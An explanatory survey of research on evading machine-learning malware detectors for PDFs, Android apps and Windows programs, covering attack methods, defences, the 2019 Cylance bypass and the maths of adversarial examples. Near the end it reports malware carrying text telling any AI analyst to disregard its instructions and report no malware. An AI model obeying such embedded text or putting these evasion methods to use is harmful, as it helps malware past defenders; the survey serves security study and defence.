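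The sum is a density term over n harmless files xᵢ, with a kernel k that falls off with distance at a rate set by h. Subtracting the sum therefore rewards the attacker for staying close to harmless files, and λ sets the size of the reward.

The term is useful because a detector's score is only meaningful near its training examples; training doesn't determine the score far from them. A search guided only by the score can get stuck far from those examples while the file is still classified as malicious. If the attacker uses a surrogate model, the search may also end where the surrogate's score is low but the real detector's is not.

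The researchers tested the attack on 500 malicious PDFs from the Contagio malware collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, using half of the files for training and half for testing. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless files. Without the density term, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear SVM. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword reached its permitted maximum, then moved on to the next. SVMs with an RBF kernel were somewhat harder to evade.

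The attack without the density term mostly stalled against neural networks. The last step of these networks converts the output to a score g between 0 and 1, which multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g). That factor is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when it is 0.999. The gradient is therefore very small for a file that the network rates as almost certainly malicious, and the search stops when a step brings too little improvement.

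The density term gave the search a slope to follow in flat regions, so the attack succeeded much more often against the neural networks and some of the RBF SVMs. The networks had looked robust only because the first search was bad at attacking them. The term hindered attacks on linear SVMs, which had no flat regions, because it drew the search away from the shortest route.

An attacker without access to the detector's weights did nearly as well. When the researchers trained surrogates on only 100 files labelled by the target detector, the success rate without the density term dropped only slightly.

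They suggested that developers could fit the boundary more tightly around the harmless files, so that the detector flags anything unlike them. The attacker would then have to imitate harmless files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must contain working malicious code. They expected a tighter boundary to cause more false alarms.

### Evolving files that still work

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, objected that earlier experiments of this kind had changed only feature values and had not produced actual malicious PDFs. They also thought it unrealistic to assume that attackers can only add content. Their attack produced working files using only the score that the detector returned for each file, without a gradient.

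The researchers attacked two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Its features include the number, position and length of objects in the file, and metadata such as the author's name. The researchers used Mimicus, an open-source re-implementation with 135 of PDFrate's 202 features. Hidost is an SVM with an RBF kernel and 6,087 features, each of which records whether a particular path exists in the file's tree of objects. Its developers had designed it to resist evasion. In their own test, what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack" raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

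The attack imitates evolution. It makes copies of a malicious PDF and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces objects in them, taking the new material from three harmless PDFs. The detector scores each variant, and a sandbox, which is an isolated virtual machine, opens it in a PDF reader and records what happens. The attack discards any variant that no longer tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original. It then makes further changes to the variants with the most harmless-looking scores, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants each. It reuses sequences of changes that worked on one file as starting points for the next.

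The researchers began with 10,980 malicious files from Contagio and kept 500 as seeds. They excluded most of the others because the files showed no malicious network activity in the sandbox, which is little indication of how easy they would be to disguise. They also required that both detectors catch each seed before the attack. PDFrate caught 1,378 of the 1,384 files left at that stage, but Hidost caught only 502. That is a poor result for a detector with a reported accuracy above 99.9 percent, although taking the files apart and rebuilding them for the experiment may have altered some of their features.

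For each detector, the attack found an evasive variant of every one of the 500 seeds. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost, even though Hidost was the one built to resist evasion. Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 used only additions, so its resistance to additions had also been overestimated.

The features explain much of this success. In one example, inserting pages from a harmless PDF lowered the PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43. The biggest contributor was the font count, which rose from 0 to 70. Most malicious files in the training data had no fonts, because their creators had not bothered to include any text. This made the font count a good predictor on the test set, but malware still works when fonts are added. Even the count of JavaScript keywords could be lowered without disabling a malicious script,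 because the keyword is optional.

Xu and colleagues considered hiding the detector's score, which would leave their search without guidance. They doubted that this would be enough, because variants that evade one detector can also evade another. Variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds, so an attacker with a copy of Hidost could get most files past PDFrate without querying it. Variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two seeds. Altering the paths that Hidost checks also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate uses, but adding pages and fonts has little effect on those paths.

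Their preferred defence was to use features that an attacker can't change without damaging the malware. They suspected that neither detector had any, and thought developers would need to analyse more deeply what a file's contents do. In the toy detector, a feature recording whether the app sends messages without the user pressing a button would separate the malware from the messaging app, but it would be much harder to extract than a list of permissions.

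### Features are not files

Android apps are harder for attackers to modify because they must still install and run afterward. An early gradient attack evaded neural-network detectors for Android malware in 50 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the network, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). But finding a list of features that evades a detector does not show that a working app with those features exists.

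*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this distinction. The problem space contains the actual files, and the feature space contains the list of numbers φ(z) that a detector computes from each file z. A feature-space attack finds a change δ that makes φ(z) + δ look harmless. The attacker then needs a real file with those features, but usually cannot run φ backwards to get one. Many different files share the same features, and some lists of features may not match any working file.

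Changing a real file also tends to change features that the attacker wanted to leave alone. The new file z′ then has the features

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η,

where η stands for the side-effect features. In the toy detector, a feature-space attacker could add the settings screen and the invite-a-friend screen and lower the score from 2 to −0.5. But the code for inviting friends reads the contact list, which has a weight of +1. The real app would score +0.5, and the detector would still catch it. The attacker has to try another combination, such as the settings screen and the map.

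Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that researchers should spell out for any attack on real files:

- which changes the attacker is able to make;
- which behaviour must survive the changes;
- how the file will remain plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which automatic clean-up steps the changes must withstand.

Some earlier attacks fail the last of these. One only added entries to an app's manifest, which a developer could undo by removing permissions the code never uses.

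The researchers also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. A feature-space test can therefore exaggerate a detector's weakness, because some of the successful feature lists may be impossible to build. It can also exaggerate the detector's strength if the perturbation budget is arbitrary, for example if the test allows 20 added features when a malware author could add 200. Feature-space tests are still common because they are easier to control. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses only feature-space tests and gives this as one reason.

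### Transplanting harmless code

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN with real apps to show that the gap can be crossed. Their program cuts working pieces of code out of harmless apps, together with everything each piece needs, and inserts them into malware. The inserted code never runs, but a static detector still extracts features from it. The program estimates the side effects of each piece and chooses pieces by their total effect on the detector's score. It may add at most one new permission to an app, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

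The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attacker knew everything about the detector, DREBIN. Every app that the program modified without a software error evaded it. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds, so one operator could disguise large numbers of malicious apps.

The evidence that the modified apps still work is weaker than in the PDF study. The researchers argue that the malicious behaviour must survive because the new code never executes, and they checked that the modified apps install and start on an emulator. Unlike Xu and colleagues, who used a sandbox, they did not compare malicious behaviour before and after the changes.

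The same attack defeated Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN designed to resist evasion. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), by Ambra Demontis and colleagues, introduced it. Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight to spread the evidence evenly over many features, so an attacker has to change more of them. A toy version might have weights of +1 and +0.5 for the two suspicious items and −0.4 for each of the three harmless ones. The malware then scores +1, and a feature-space attacker needs all three harmless items, instead of two, to get it below zero. With the side effect of the invite-a-friend screen, even three would not be enough. But a real detector has weights for thousands of harmless items, so the attacker can keep adding more.

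Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but the finished apps differed little in size and other general statistics from those made to evade plain DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Evening out the weights also lowered detection when nobody was attacking. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, plain DREBIN detected 90 percent and Sec-SVM 69 percent.

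A more radical defence is a monotone classifier, in which adding a feature can raise the score but never lower it. A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights are negative. If the three harmless items in the toy detector have a weight of zero, the malware scores +2 no matter how many screens and maps its author adds. But the genuine messaging app also scores +2, so the detector raises a false alarm. The detector's developer could raise the threshold to let the messaging app pass, but the malware would then pass too, even without padding.

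Incer and colleagues tested monotone classifiers on Windows malware in 2018. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the classifiers had many false positives and detected 13 percent less malware on average, and choosing suitable features by hand took considerable work. Monotone classifiers also don't protect against deletions, and most of the variants that evaded Hidost included deletions. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also evade monotone classifiers by starting from a harmless app and inserting as little malicious code as possible, but they had not tried this.

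### Robust Android detection in 2025 and 2026

A competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning compared several of these defences under the same rules. Entrants trained their detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022. To qualify for the attack tests, a detector could wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of harmless apps. In the feature-space test, the attacker knew the detector's features and had unlimited access to its scores. In the problem-space test, the attacker modified real apps without knowing the model or its features.

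The table shows the percentage of malicious apps that each detector caught.

| Detector | No attack | Up to 25 features changed | Up to 100 features changed | Real apps modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

C-PCT is a neural network that its developers update in stages as new apps appear. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues developed DeepTrust, which won the feature-space test. It relies mainly on adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. In a separate experiment with a simpler network, adversarial training raised the detection rate from 15 to 38 percent when the attacker could change 25 features, but only from 5 to 10 percent when the attacker could change 100. The share of harmless apps wrongly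 flagged rose from 0.4 to 1.6 percent, so some of the improvement may have come from the network being more likely to flag any app.

DeepTrust combines two such networks in sequence. If the more robust network gives an app a high enough score, its verdict is final. Otherwise the app goes to the second network, which gives a verdict only if its own conditions are met. If they are not, the first network's score determines the result. The two networks represent apps differently, and the designers argue that an attacker who has lowered one network's score must start again on the other without knowing which network produced the answer.

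This may make the search harder without making successful changes any rarer. The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiments also seemed robust until the researchers improved the search, and an attack designed for DeepTrust's sequence might do better than the standard attack in the competition. The figure of 77.7 percent for modified apps also needs caution, because it comes from an attacker who knew neither the model nor its features, and DeepTrust was not an official entry in that test.

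Even the winner missed four out of five malicious apps when the attacker could change 100 features. Robustness to attack was also largely unrelated to robustness to distribution shift. Plain DREBIN, which had detected no malicious apps under the strongest feature-space attack, got the best result in the part of the competition that tested detectors on newer apps.

Hiding the scores has become a weaker defence since the PDF experiments. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that receives only the detector's verdict, "malicious" or "harmless". It uses reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, and first practises on a surrogate detector trained on different data. At each step, the program chooses whether to insert another piece of harmless code or submit the app to the detector. Unlike older attacks, it carries over what it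 has learned from one app to the next. It succeeded in 78.8 percent of cases on average across seven Android detectors. Transferring the learned strategy to a new detector had a success rate 82 percent higher, in relative terms, than transferring finished apps.

The same attack can generate examples for adversarial training. Detectors trained on these examples kept the attack's success rate below 17 percent, even against white-box attackers. Detectors trained instead on examples from the older transplantation attack were more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. Adversarial training also gave less protection as the attacker gained pieces of code that the defender had not trained on.

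Android detectors also need regular retraining because apps change. McFadden and colleagues found that ordinary retraining on selected new apps restored the accuracy that detectors had lost over time but reduced their resistance to attack. A modified procedure that combined retraining with adversarial training preserved both accuracy and resistance.

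## Evading detectors of malicious Windows programs

The PDF and Android studies attacked detectors built for research. Researchers working on Windows malware have also tested their altered files against commercial antivirus products, many of which now include static classifiers. Most of this work starts with two detectors that anyone can download.

### MalConv and EMBER

A Windows program file starts with headers that the operating system uses to load it. A table of sections comes next, then the sections themselves, which hold the code and data. Changing one byte of code can stop the program from running, but the format has room for bytes that do nothing. Compilers leave gaps between sections, and Windows ignores anything after the last section.

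MalConv, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and learns what to look for in training, instead of relying on features designed by people. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) describes its structure. The network converts each byte into eight numbers and divides the file into windows of 500 bytes. Each of its 128 filters scores every window on how well it matches a pattern learned in training. The network keeps only each filter's highest score, a step called max pooling, and its last layers turn these 128 scores into a probability that the file is malicious. MalConv reads up to 2 megabytes of a file, or 4,195 windows, but at most 128 windows can affect the result.

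Max pooling also discards the position of each match. Suppose a toy version has two filters, A for code that overwrites files and B for code that draws menus, and flags a program if A's highest value minus B's is above zero. A malicious program has highest values of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so it scores 0.6. Its author adds one window at the end of the file, with a value of 0.1 for A and 1.2 for B. A's highest value is still 0.9, but B's is now 1.2, and the score falls to −0.3, so the program is no longer flagged. The added window never runs, but the network cannot take that into account.

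EMBER is a public dataset that the security firm Endgame released in 2018 with a trained detector. Its creators can't legally distribute the harmless programs, so they publish features of each file instead. The first edition described about a million files, and more than 600 publications have cited it, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025). The second edition has 2,381 features, which cover each file's headers and sections, the functions it imports from Windows, its readable text and the frequency of each byte value.

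The EMBER detector is a gradient-boosted decision tree model. Its score is the sum of the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The score jumps when a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees and stays flat in between, so an attacker can't follow its gradient and needs another kind of search.

In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021) tested public versions of both detectors on 15,000 malicious and 15,000 harmless programs. The EMBER model caught 95 percent of the malware and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of the harmless programs, while MalConv caught 69 percent and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent.

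### Four ways to alter a program

An attack has to leave the malware working. Demetrio and Coull (2020) note in *Adversarial EXEmples* that earlier attacks either added bytes in places the program does not use or ran each altered copy in a sandbox and discarded the broken ones, which is slow.

In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each file and used MalConv's gradient to choose them. Byte values work like letters of an alphabet, so a byte can't be moved a small step in a useful direction. MalConv represents each byte as eight numbers, so they computed the gradient for those numbers and chose the byte value whose numbers lay closest to that direction. The attack got 60 percent of 200 malicious files past MalConv, while random bytes had little effect. They had trained this copy of MalConv on only about 6,600 files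 and acknowledged that the small dataset might have made evasion easier.

Hyrum Anderson of Endgame and four colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the detector's verdict. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, a program trained by reinforcement learning makes up to ten edits per file, choosing from about ten kinds, such as renaming a section, adding an unused import or compressing the file. Against a decision-tree model similar to EMBER's, 10 to 24 percent of new files evaded detection, depending on the collection they came from. With edits chosen at random, 9 to 23 percent did, so the training contributed very little.

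Anderson and colleagues expected every edit to leave the malware working, but two of the ten altered files they ran failed. Some malware deliberately breaks the rules of the file format in ways that Windows tolerates but editing tools do not. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) argues that a detector should quarantine malware even if it no longer runs properly. But a broken copy is useless to its author, so the published evasion rates probably overstate how many usable files the edits produced.

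The attack by Demetrio and colleagues injects pieces of harmless programs into the malware, either at the end of the file or as new sections. It looks for the injection s that minimises

F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λC(s), using at most T queries.

The original malware is x, and s lists how much to take from each of 75 harmless sections. The altered file is x ⊕ s, f is the detector's score, and C(s) is the number of bytes added. The constant λ sets the penalty for size, because a much larger file would attract attention. The search is evolutionary, like the one Xu and colleagues used on PDFs, but it needs no sandbox because the original code is unchanged.

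With a very small penalty and 500 queries, the EMBER model detected 14 percent of the altered files, but the attack added an average of 1,227 kilobytes to each. With a much larger penalty, the average addition fell to 356 kilobytes and the model detected 57 percent. The original files averaged 343 kilobytes, so even the smaller addition roughly doubled their size. Harmless programs vary so much in size that a larger file is not suspicious in itself.

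Hiding the score from the attacker made little difference. An attacker who saw only verdicts and made 500 queries reduced the EMBER model's detection rate to 21 percent by adding an average of 830 kilobytes. A comparable attack using scores reduced it to 22 percent by adding 643 kilobytes. Even 30 verdicts per file reduced detection to 31 percent, although the injections were larger. Each query took less than a second.

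A developer can counter some of these attacks by removing unused content before classification. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) therefore altered the instructions that the malware runs. One method replaces instructions with equivalents, such as subtracting −16 instead of adding 16, or reorders them where the order makes no difference. Another moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gap with instructions whose effects cancel out. The attack keeps a change only if it shifts the network's output toward the classification the attacker wants.

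The researchers tested the attack on three neural networks that read raw bytes, including two of the MalConv type, with 100 malicious files for each. Moving code got at least 92 percent of the files past every network, even when it increased their size by only 1 percent. Replacing and reordering instructions without moving code worked on 52 percent at best. The attack needed guidance from the network, since 200 rounds of random changes got at most four files past any network.

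| What the attack changes | What the attacker knows | Files tested | Share evading detection | Queries or attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes added at the end | MalConv's weights | 200 | 60% | Up to 20 rounds of gradient calculation |
| Up to ten edits, chosen by reinforcement learning | Verdict only | Up to 200 from each of four collections | 10–24% | Up to 10 edits per file, after 50,000 in training |
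| Injected harmless content | Score or verdict | 500 | Up to 86% (EMBER model), 96% (MalConv) | 10–510 queries per file |
| The program's own instructions | Weights of three neural networks | 100 per network | Up to 52% without moving code, 92–100% with it | Up to 200 rounds, repeated 10 times per file |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks. The 500 files in the injection study were a random sample from a collection in which MalConv missed 31 percent of the malware even without the attack, so the attack did not cause all of the 96 percent evasion rate. Lucas and colleagues used only files that the networks had detected with high confidence, which makes their result stronger, but they counted a file as evading if any one of ten attempts succeeded. They also labelled a program malicious only if more than 40 antivirus engines agreed, so their networks were trained on clear cases.

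Adding content to a file can never lower its score in a monotone classifier, which should protect against injected content. Fleshman and colleagues tried something similar with MalConv by allowing no negative weights in its last layer. This does not make the network monotone, because an addition to the file can still lower one of the values that an earlier layer passes to the last. Lucas and colleagues found that networks with this defence were as vulnerable to an older attack as networks without it.

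### The same attacks on a much larger model

Academic researchers rarely have as much malware as an antivirus firm. Suciu and colleagues, two of whom worked at the security firm FireEye, trained MalConv on 12.5 million programs. They trained a second copy on 8,598 programs, about as many as in Kolosnjaji and colleagues' dataset. They also tested the public copy trained on EMBER. On the same test files, the copy trained on 12.5 million programs was 89 percent accurate and the copy trained on 8,598 was 73 percent accurate.

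They then attacked each model with 400 malicious files that it had classified correctly. The table shows the share that evaded detection after the attacker added 10,000 bytes.

| Added bytes | Small model | EMBER copy | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied from the start of harmless files | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Chosen with a single gradient calculation | 1% | 33% | 71% |

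Copying harmless bytes was the only one of these attacks that worked better against the small model, and it barely worked against the large one. Suciu and colleagues think the small model had memorised particular byte sequences from its few harmless examples. They also tried to reproduce the attack of Kolosnjaji and colleagues, which recalculates the gradient many times, but no files evaded detection. Some of the added bytes kept cycling through the same values. The two teams had filled the unused part of MalConv's input differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

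The gradient attack, by contrast, was far more successful against the model with more training data. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned more about byte sequences, so that one gradient calculation gave the attacker more information. The small model may have seemed resistant for the same reason as the neural networks in the PDF study, which were only hard to search. Either way, its 1 percent evasion rate would be a poor reason to choose it over the large model.

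The 1 percent success rate for copied bytes is consistent with the later success of injected harmless content. Demetrio and colleagues searched for the most effective combination of sections and added hundreds of kilobytes, while Suciu and colleagues copied at most 10,000 bytes without any search.

Changing bytes in the gaps between a file's sections is more effective than adding bytes at the end. In a sample of 200 malicious files, the first half megabyte supplied 79 percent of the windows that MalConv used, and 13 percent of the files were already so large that MalConv would not read bytes added at the end. When Suciu and colleagues changed about 1,000 bytes in the gaps, 27 percent of files evaded the large model, compared with roughly 20 percent when they added the same number at the end. A changed byte in a gap shares its window with existing content, so the attacker doesn't have to build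 a whole window.

### Transfer to commercial products

VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines on each submitted file, which makes it convenient for testing whether an attack designed against one detector also works on others. Demetrio and colleagues submitted 200 malicious files before and after altering them to evade the EMBER model. On average, 46.6 engines detected an original file and 34.5 detected the altered version, so the attack evaded about 12 engines it had never queried. The researchers had expected the attack not to affect most commercial products.

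Nine of the engines belonged to well-known business products, and the effect on them varied. One product's detection rate fell from 93.5 to 30.5 percent, while another's fell from 83.5 to 73 percent.

Adding 50 kilobytes of random content to each file evaded nearly six engines, about half as many as the optimised attack. Anderson and colleagues also found in 2018 that random changes reduced detection. For one collection, the median number of detections fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 with their trained program and to 16 with random edits. Many engines evidently relied on details that almost any change to the file would disturb, so this part of the drop is not really due to a weakness transferring from another model.

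Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, reported a much less favourable result for the attacker. They used the attack from *Malware Makeover* to rewrite 2,765 malicious programs, aiming to evade MalConv, but MalConv still detected more than a third of them. They then tested all the rewritten files against two other kinds of detector: a random forest using some of the EMBER features, and ssdeep, which computes fingerprints of many parts of a file and compares them with those of known malware.

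| Detector | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv (the target) | 80.1% | 38.2% |
| Random forest with EMBER features | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| ssdeep | 100% | 97.1% |

The figures for ssdeep make it look better than it is, because its database contained the fingerprints of the original test files and it only had to match altered copies to them. The random forest is a fairer comparison, and the attack barely affected it. In the other direction, files altered to evade the random forest made no difference to MalConv's detection rate, although the tools could process only about a third of the malware for that test.

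Even two models of the same design may not share weaknesses. Suciu and colleagues tested the files that had evaded one copy of MalConv on a second copy trained on different data. At most 2 out of 400 evaded the second copy.

These results are compatible with the losses on VirusTotal. An average loss of 12 engines out of 46.6 means that about three quarters of the engines that detected the original file also detected the altered one. The injection attack makes large changes to features that many detectors measure, such as the number of sections, the readable text and the mix of byte values. The rewriting attack makes small changes to code that are tailored to one network's filters, and these changes barely affect a detector that counts strings and sections.

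Similarity between the surrogate and the target probably also matters. Lucas and colleagues report that their rewritten files evaded some commercial products, with a success rate of 85 percent in some cases. They suspect that those products relied too heavily on static machine learning. Some security firms use networks much like the ones the researchers attacked.

Defenders have reason to run several different detectors. Salman and colleagues found that a majority vote among the three they used greatly reduced the attack's success. An attacker who has to evade only one product is more likely to succeed, especially if they know in advance which product it is. Tests on VirusTotal can't show how much more likely, because its engines lack some of the protections that the same vendors install on customers' computers.

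### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In early 2019, BlackBerry acquired Cylance, which sold an antivirus product based on machine learning. That July, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that they had found a way to make the product accept known malware. They had examined a copy of the software and found that it favoured files resembling certain trusted programs, including a video game. Adding text from the game to a malicious file was enough to make the product classify it as safe.

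Skylight Cyber reported that this worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for nearly 90 percent of a larger set of 384. BlackBerry Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a universal bypass and said it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company corrected the fault on its servers within days and prepared an update for customers' computers. It said it had added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

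The researchers needed neither gradients nor a long series of queries, because one addition worked for most files. Reverse-engineering the product to find out what it favoured took considerable skill, but afterwards anyone with a text editor could have repeated the attack until the vendor fixed the flaw.

### What malware authors actually do

For decades, malware writers have had simpler ways to evade detectors than computing gradients. Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues made a similar point in the title of their 2023 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. One of the most common methods is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and restores it only when it runs, so a static detector can examine little of the original code. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, cite packing as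 an existing way to transform a whole file, whereas much of the academic work assumed that attackers could only add features.

The 2018 experiments with reinforcement learning support this argument. In three of the four malware collections, packing was the edit that most often got a file past the detector. Choosing edits at random also worked almost as well as using the trained agent, so a malware author trying to evade that detector would have gained little from studying machine learning.

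But packing can stop working once a detector has seen enough packed malware. Demetrio and colleagues applied a popular packing program to 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files. The scores of the malicious files hardly changed, and both the EMBER model and MalConv tended to rate the packed harmless files as malicious. Most packed files in the training data are malware, so the models had learned to treat packing as a warning sign. Lucas and colleagues also found that a popular packer made malware more likely to be detected, and they argue that optimised changes become more attractive as the old methods fail.

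That prediction is reasonable, but it is not evidence that malware authors have made the switch. They could also use a less familiar packer, write new malware or steal a trusted company's signing certificate. Optimisation is no longer much of an obstacle, since the injection attack takes a few minutes per file and its code is public. Its main drawback for an attacker is that every query to a commercial product may give the vendor a copy of the malware.

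EMBER2024 includes the best recent collection of malware that evaded real products. Joyce and colleagues gathered more than 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They set aside 6,315 malicious files, 4,844 of them for Windows, that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus engines detected at first. When VirusTotal scanned each of these files again at least 30 days later, at least five unrelated engines detected it.

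A new decision-tree model trained on the dataset's Windows files also had trouble with the initially undetected malware. It scored a random harmless program above a random malicious one about 0.2 percent of the time on ordinary test files, and 3.4 percent of the time when the malicious program came from this group. The researchers' preferred measure, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.998 to 0.635. Some of that drop occurred because the second test mixed far fewer malicious files with the same harmless ones.

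The dataset doesn't show how the files evaded detection. Some may have been deliberately disguised, while others may belong to malware families that no vendor had seen before. On the 2,709 test files from 75 families absent from the training data, the general model did worse than on ordinary malware, though better than on the initially undetected files. *EMBER2024* is therefore good evidence that real malware gets past static detectors, but not that malware developers used adversarial machine learning.

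The labelling method also misses the most successful evasions. Joyce and colleagues label a file harmless if no engine detects it at least 30 days after it first appeared. An outsider whose malware escapes every engine for longer than that may therefore get it into the dataset labelled as harmless, and a model trained on the data will learn to accept similar files.

Security analysts now use large language models to read a suspicious program's code and explain what it does, and some malware authors have begun to put text in their programs to manipulate these models. In June 2025 the security firm Check Point described a malware prototype, uploaded to VirusTotal that month, that contained a passage in English telling any AI system that read it to disregard its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the passage on two OpenAI models, and it failed against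 both. The malware itself appeared unfinished.

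## Why small changes cross a decision boundary

A malware author can add hundreds of kilobytes to a program because nobody looks at the bytes. An attacker who alters an image may need to hide the change from people, but image classifiers make mistakes even after changes too small for a person to see. Researchers have disagreed about the reason since 2013.

### Ostriches and a gibbon

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. For a photograph x and a wrong label l, they looked for a small change r that would minimise

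c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

The loss is low when the network is confident that the label is l, and c sets the penalty for larger changes. With "ostrich" as the wrong label, the method produced photographs that looked untouched but that AlexNet classified as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The researchers report finding such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

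Random changes to an image are much less harmful than changes designed to fool the classifier. On the MNIST handwritten digits, designed distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet half of them still got the correct label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method that needs one calculation instead of a search. In their best-known example, they changed each number representing a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet labelled the panda a gibbon. On MNIST they changed pixels by up to 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. A linear classifier then got 99.9 percent of the digits wrong, and a deeper network got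 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues trace the effect to simple arithmetic. A linear classifier computes the score f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, so changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by changing every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the score moves by

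ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Take an image of 784 pixels, weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and a score of 2. The absolute weights add up to 39.2, so a change of 2/39.2, or 0.051 per pixel, brings the score to zero. (A black pixel can't get any darker, so on real digits the attacker would need somewhat more.)

If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the contributions cancel. The score then typically moves by ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which is 0.051 × 0.05 × 28, or about 0.07. The worst-case change moves it √784 = 28 times as far. To move the score by 2, random changes would have to be about 1.4 per pixel, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

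Larger images are not necessarily easier to attack. Suppose a developer splits each pixel into four identical ones and divides the weights by four, so that every image keeps its score. The absolute weights still add up to 39.2, and the attacker still needs to change each pixel by 0.051. Random changes of that size now move the score by only 0.036, so the classifier looks more robust to noise although it is no safer from attack. An attack needs only a small change to each pixel when the sum of the absolute weights is large compared with the score of a typical image, as happens when a classifier adds up many weak clues.

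### The distance to the boundary

For a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of the weight list. In the example that is 2/1.4, or 1.43. Two images of random noise are typically about 11 apart, so the boundary is comparatively close. If the perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel instead of the total length, the smallest per-pixel change that reaches the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, the 0.051 found above.

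A neural network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. It passes the image through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Close to a particular image, however, its score is approximately linear:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

The gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel, takes the place of w, so the estimated distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. When there are many classes, f is the score of the correct class minus that of one rival, and the nearest boundary is the one with the rival that gives the smallest distance. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between x and the boundary.

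Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. The factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, about 790,000, is an upper limit on how much the whole network could magnify a change. A small limit would have guaranteed that no tiny change could alter the label, but a large one doesn't show that such changes exist.

### Following the gradient

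The calculation behind the panda example is the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

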